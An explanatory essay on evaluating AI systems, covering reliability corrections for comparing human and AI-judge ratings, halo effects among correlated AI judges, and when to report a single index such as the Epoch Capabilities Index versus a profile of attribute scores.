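Spearman's correction for random error shows roughly how much of the disagreement is noise. It divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Given the agreement shown in the table, the average of three AI judges has a reliability of about 0.94 for guardedness and 0.59 for deference.

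- Guardedness: 0.60 / √(0.43 × 0.94) = 0.94
- Deference: 0.14 / √(0.20 × 0.59) = 0.41

People and AI judges seem to rate almost the same thing when they rate guardedness, and random error explains most of their disagreement. Random error doesn't explain most of their disagreement about deference, so the two groups probably understand that word differently. The figures are approximate because some answers had only two judges.

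The same correction weakens another of Contreras's findings. The AI judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the average length of a system's answers, while the human ratings correlated at 0.44. Contreras takes this as evidence that AI judges reduce verbosity to word count while people give length moderate weight. But the human averages for verbosity had a reliability of 0.31. Dividing 0.44 by √0.31 gives 0.79, so people may rely on length nearly as much as the AI judges do.

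Agreement with experts varies in a similar way. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that correlated AI judges' scores with those of medical experts and found correlations from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The lowest were mostly for open-ended counselling and for clinical texts scored on several dimensions, where an evaluator would most want a separate score for each attribute. GPT-4o, for instance, reached only 0.48 on counselling replies with five subjective safety criteria.

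Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, found that AI models compared better with human examiners on delivery than on task completion. Ten AI models and two certified examiners marked 120 pieces of writing by American students of Chinese, 30 for each of four tasks. On task completion, the two examiners agreed with each other more than any model agreed with either of them, on all four tasks. On delivery, the best model did better than the second examiner on three of the four tasks. With only 30 texts per task and ten models to choose from, some of those three results are probably due to chance.

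Jiao and colleagues also measured each rater's consistency by calculating Cronbach's alpha across their trait scores. This is risky when a halo effect is possible, because a rater who gave every trait the same mark would have a perfect alpha of 1.

### Does a second AI judge help?

Adding a second rater reveals less about halo with AI judges than with people, because AI judges' verdicts are not independent. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers rather than text. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96% of the other judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been independent.

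When judges share impressions, attributes look more closely related, even if a different judge rates each one. In the earlier example of workplace ratings, a rater's impression of a person accounted for 30% of the variance, and ratings of two attributes by two different raters correlated at 0.30. If the raters' impressions correlated at 0.6, as those of two AI judges might, the correlation between the ratings would be 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.48. An analyst would then mistake some of the halo for a general factor in the people being rated.

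In many cases, AI judges nevertheless agree with human labels about as well as individual people do. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, several people rated the answers in six of the sets. On four of the six, the AI judges' average agreement with the labels was higher than one person's agreement with the other people. On long answers to general questions, for example, the judges scored 0.46 and people 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison slightly favours the judges, because the labels they were compared with averaged ratings from one more person. The clear exception was learners' essays, where the judges scored 0.18 and people 0.50, partly because the judges marked more harshly.

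An AI judge can agree well with people and still exaggerate the general factor. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI systems on business decisions, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores correlated better with those of human evaluators than the evaluators' scores did with one another. But DeepSeek rated the best systems too high and the worst too low. The paper attributes the high correlation to this wider spread, but stretching all scores equally leaves a correlation unchanged. The wider spread would inflate the general factor if the judge exaggerated differences in overall quality more than differences between criteria. Suppose each criterion's score is the sum of overall quality and an independent part specific to that criterion, both with a variance of 1, so that two criteria correlate at 0.5. A judge that stretched only the differences in overall quality by half would raise the variance of overall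 quality to 2.25 and the correlation to 2.25 / 3.25 = 0.69.

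## When should an evaluation report one number, and when a profile?

A summary score that combines sound scores on separate attributes is easy to use and often more precise than any of them. But someone has to choose the weights, and the right weights depend on what the reader wants to decide.

### The case for one number

Averaging test scores reduces error. In the six-attribute example, 30% of the variance in each test is unique to that test, but only 8% of the variance in the average is unique to individual tests. The same happens on real leaderboards. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine evaluations. One of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, has only 66 tasks, so a model's score on it can have a standard error of about 6 points. The test counts for 10% of the index, so a 6-point error moves the index by only 0.6 points.

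Noisy columns also encourage people to explain differences that aren't there. Suppose a leaderboard gives ten attribute scores for each of 20 models, and no model has any real strengths or weaknesses relative to its general level. With 90% intervals, about 20 of the 200 scores will still appear to differ from the model's general level. Haberman's rule for subscores, which drops a column if the total predicts the column's true score better than its observed score does, would remove some of these false differences.

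Choosing weights may also matter less than people expect. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared equal weights with weights fitted by regression. These are the correlations between each method's predictions and the outcomes, with the fitted weights tested on new cases:

| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
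| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by university staff | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights beat equal weights only in the largest study, which had 78 patients per predictor. Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per predictor before it beats equal weights. For an index of nine evaluations, that would mean 135 to 180 models with a measured outcome, such as success at a company's own work, and few buyers have measured more than a handful.

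Equal weights do well because different weightings usually produce similar totals. If two attributes X and Y are in standard units and correlate at r, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

This is 0.80 when X and Y are unrelated, and 0.97 at the average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's benchmarks.

The result holds only if the attributes are in standard units, because an average of raw scores gives more influence to tests with a wider spread. The evaluator must also know that a higher score on each attribute is better for the outcome, and the attributes should not correlate negatively. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between the benchmarks MATH and MuSR in a selected group of 188 models. In that group, no summary score can correlate above √((1 − 0.64) / 2) = 0.42 with both. Across all 4,576 models on the same leaderboard, MATH and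 MuSR correlate at about 0.50, which raises the limit to 0.87.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

A plain average needs every model to have taken the same tests, which is rare over long periods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Their method, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark:

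expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50% on average when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

Models that took several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that took different ones. Suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 0.1. Model X took only the old one and Model Z only the new one, and each scored 50%. Model Y took both and scored 80% on the old and 20% on the new. The formula puts Y 13.9 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 13.9 points below the new one's. The new benchmark is therefore 27.7 points harder, and Z is 27.7 points ahead of X.

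This calculation assumes that both benchmarks depend on the same ability. If Y specialized in what the new benchmark tests and scored 50% on it, the estimated gap between X and Z would halve to 13.9 points. Having many linking models reduces the problem, unless they share a specialty. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Their prediction errors show a pattern like Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component, and a strength in Gemini models on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images.

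Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives each model a 90% interval. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its level. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index has weights too, although nobody sets them by hand. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML, another benchmark, has a slope of 0.08, so as a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. If the two are equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score near 50% counts for roughly (0.21 / 0.08)² ≈ 7 times as much as a similar WeirdML score. That weight reflects how well ARC-AGI separates models, not how useful its puzzles are. As Ho and colleagues point out, splitting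 one benchmark into two similar halves would also roughly double its weight.

### When weights decide the ranking

| | First attribute | Second attribute | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 82 | 60 | 71 |
| System B | 76 | 70 | 73 |

System B leads at equal weights. A scores 6 points higher than B on the first attribute and 10 points lower on the second. If the first attribute has weight w and the second has 1 − w, A leads when 6w > 10(1 − w), which means w must be above 0.625. For someone who cares twice as much about the first attribute as the second, w is 2/3, so A is the better choice.

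We can also sometimes be more certain of the profile than of the ranking. Suppose each of the four scores has a standard error of 2 points. B's lead at equal weights is then 2 points with a margin of error of 4, so it could easily be chance. But A's lead of 6 on the first attribute and B's lead of 10 on the second both exceed their margin of error of 5.5. We would know that the systems have different strengths without knowing which has the higher average.

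When AI models score close together, their ranking can depend on how the attributes are weighted. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of agents that run an online shop, gives business results a weight of 0.7, reliability 0.2 and continuity 0.1. Changing the weights to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 leaves the top four of its seven models in the same order, but GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two would tie at a reliability weight of about 0.31, which is not an extreme choice. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how far prompts change the way models express themselves, the same four models came top under every composite tried, but the order of the first three depended on the weights. By contrast, the ranking of 13 models in *FinTrace* (2026), a test of financial tasks, hardly changed when the researchers dropped single metrics or rebalanced groups of them.

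The choice of questions has a similar effect. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored models using only questions that showed little bias towards particular model families. This reversed only 2.5–4.2% of comparisons between families. On four of the five benchmarks, the reversals beyond the number expected by chance were concentrated among models with nearly tied scores.

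Sha and Zhao's results look much worse for summary scores. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, weighting the benchmarks randomly changed the top model 38% of the time, and the model that led under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 on MATH. But random weights can be extreme, and a leaderboard with thousands of models, many of them near-copies, will have many nearly tied for first place. Together, the studies suggest that a summary score can usually separate strong models from weak ones, but often can't identify the best of several good ones.

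When people disagree about weights, weighting the attributes equally can be useful, as in a case Dawes describes. In the 1970s, officials and campaigners in Denver argued over which bullet the police should use. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers which qualities mattered, then had ballistics experts score each bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally. This led to a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the existing one.

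Only eight bullets were worth considering, because for each of the others there was a bullet that matched or beat it on both stopping power and risk. An AI buyer can also start by removing every model that another model beats on all the relevant attributes. The Denver weights were less neutral than they seemed, because the two risks were almost perfectly correlated and risk therefore received about two-thirds of the weight. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, which correlate at 0.96, similarly give extra weight to what they both measure.

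### When an average is the wrong rule

Suppose a hospital needs an AI system that scores at least 95 on spotting dangerous drug interactions.

| | Writing notes | Summarising records | Drug interactions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 99 | 99 | 84 | 94 |
| Second system | 90 | 90 | 96 | 92 |

The first system has the higher average but scores below the required 95 on drug interactions. It still leads, by 93.7 to 92.0, under a geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores. Giving drug interactions more weight would reverse this ranking, but another system could still make up for dangerous errors with good enough notes. The hospital should first exclude systems that score below 95 on drug interactions, then compare the rest on other attributes.

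Some benchmarks build minimum requirements into individual tasks. In the Artificial Analysis index, a model gets no credit for a task on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software use, if it breaks one of the task's rules. But the index is a weighted average in which this test counts for 5%, so a model that broke a rule in every task would lose at most 5 points, which it could make up on other tests.

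Minimum requirements can also reject good systems. If a good system has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 60% chance of passing them all. Evaluators should therefore reserve minimums for failures that nothing else can make up for, and test those attributes thoroughly. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent trials with no failures.

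### Four kinds of decision

| Decision | What to report | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking progress over years | One index | Whether the trend survives a change of benchmarks |
| Choosing among models released together | A profile, with rankings under several weightings | Whether the leaders change within reasonable weights |
| Buying for one task | Results on that task, or an average of the closest attributes | Cost, speed and the size of any errors |
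| Clearing a safety threshold | Pass or fail on each requirement | Whether the whole interval is on the safe side |

A single index is most useful for tracking progress. No single benchmark covers the whole period, because early models score near zero on hard tests and recent ones score near 100% on easy tests. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the best scores had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

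Changes in the trend need more care. When Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting sudden acceleration on simulated data that contained none, it falsely detected one 38% of the time. The trend can also shift while the ranking stays stable. Zhu cites a price index for AI in which removing benchmarks suspected of contamination left the model ranking almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.998) but shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

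**Models released together** differ less in general level, so their profiles matter more. Zhu recommends comparing models within one release window. The evaluator should state a range of weights that users might reasonably hold and report every model that ranks first under some weights in that range. If two models swap places within the range, reporting them as tied with different strengths is more accurate than ranking them first and second.

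**For one task**, the overall index can be a poor guide. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on the Artificial Analysis index, but at 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. The best evidence is a trial on the buyer's own work. Without one, the buyer can reasonably use an equal-weight average of the two or three most relevant attributes, because fitting weights requires a lot of data. Price and speed should be reported alongside that average. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports the average cost, time and output per task for each model.

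**For a safety threshold**, the evaluator needs a profile and also has to set the limits before seeing the results. Otherwise it is tempting to set them just below the preferred system's scores.

### Does a new benchmark deserve its own column?

Zhu proposes a two-test protocol for anyone who thinks a new benchmark measures something distinct.

1. **Structural test.** Remove the release-date trend from every benchmark, including the new one. Fit a model with correlated factors to what remains, and check whether the new benchmark's loading separates from the general factor.
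2. **Predictive test.** Run a held-out prediction with the new benchmark as the target. It passes if several factors from the other benchmarks predict it better than their plain average does and the interval for the gain excludes zero. Zhu advises using a linear method such as ridge regression and reporting results from decision trees beside it.

| Structural test | Predictive test | Interpretation |
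|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The benchmark adds an ability of its own |
| Fail | Pass | It shares structure with other benchmarks beyond the general factor, but forms no separate factor |
| Fail | Fail | It measures general progress again, or something no other benchmark measures |
| Pass | Fail | The factor may be too uncertain to help prediction, so the test needs more models |

The first two interpretations and the first half of the third are Zhu's. The second half follows because held-out prediction can't detect an ability that only one benchmark measures. Zhu recommends checking such a benchmark against an outcome outside the suite.

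Passing the predictive test shows that the other benchmarks contain more than one useful dimension. The new benchmark may still contain nothing they lack, so passing is limited support for giving it its own column. If the other benchmarks predict its scores very well, it may be redundant.

It also helps to compare a new benchmark's reliability with the share of its variance that other benchmarks explain. Suppose a second set of questions shows that the new benchmark's scores have a reliability of 0.95. If the other benchmarks explain 93% of the variance on new models, a separate column would add almost nothing. If they explain only 60%, about 35% of the variance is stable and unexplained, which is good evidence that the benchmark measures something new, though it doesn't show whether that matters to users.

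### What to publish beside a summary score

To judge a summary score, readers need its weights, the attribute scores with their uncertainty, the correlations between attributes, and the share of variance that the summary leaves out. The two best-known index makers already publish much of this.

| | Epoch AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Method and code, from which readers can work out each benchmark's influence | A percentage for every evaluation |
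| Attribute scores and uncertainty | Benchmark scores, with 90% intervals for the general and domain indices | Scores on each evaluation, with the number of questions and repeats |
| Correlations | A matrix for 15 benchmarks | Readers can calculate them from the scores, as Zhu did |
| Variance left out | Correlations between the index and those 15 benchmarks | Readers can calculate it from the scores |

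Epoch AI reports that its index has a median correlation of 0.90 with those benchmarks, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. Squaring these correlations shows that the index accounts for about 81% of the variance in rankings on a typical benchmark, but only 21% on the one it matches least. These percentages are slightly too high because each benchmark is part of the index. A fuller report would also separate the remaining variance into noise and differences that recur when the test is repeated.

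Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall score of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares domain scores with overall scores and finds that Claude's relative strength in software engineering persists across most generations, while its relative weakness in mathematics may be shrinking.

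These domain scores are useful for comparing models but not for studying long-term trends, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index. Some are also imprecise, since a domain score can rest on only two benchmarks. The uncertainty interval is then rough too, because Epoch AI calculates it partly by resampling a model's benchmark results, and resampling two results can produce only three combinations.

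An index that publishes its weights should also publish a record of how they have changed. Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index five times between January and October 2026, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. In June it removed IFBench, the test of instruction following, and replaced τ²-Bench with another test. Those two benchmarks fell outside the main group when Zhu sorted the twelve by their correlations. Artificial Analysis had other reasons to update its tests, but dropping the benchmarks that correlate least with the rest strengthens an index's general factor even if the models stay the same. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench separately on new models, which is useful to buyers who care about instruction following.

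### Do more columns give developers more targets?

One objection to profiles is that every published column gives developers another score to train for and advertise. If ten equally good models are rated on nine independent columns, each model has a 61% chance of coming first in at least one by luck, so most developers could claim to lead at something.

But developers can raise a single index by working on whichever component is easiest to improve. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make its index overrate some models. On the Artificial Analysis index, for example, FrontierCode 2.0 has a weight of 15%, so a 10-point gain on it adds 1.5 points to the total even if nothing else improves. Someone who sees only the total might take that for general progress, whereas the separate scores show where the gain came from.

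Hiding the columns therefore makes this kind of optimisation harder to notice but doesn't remove the reason for it. It helps more to keep the questions private, as Artificial Analysis does with the 657 tasks in AutomationBench-AA. Evaluators can also deal with selective advertising by choosing the columns before testing and marking leads within the margin of error as ties.
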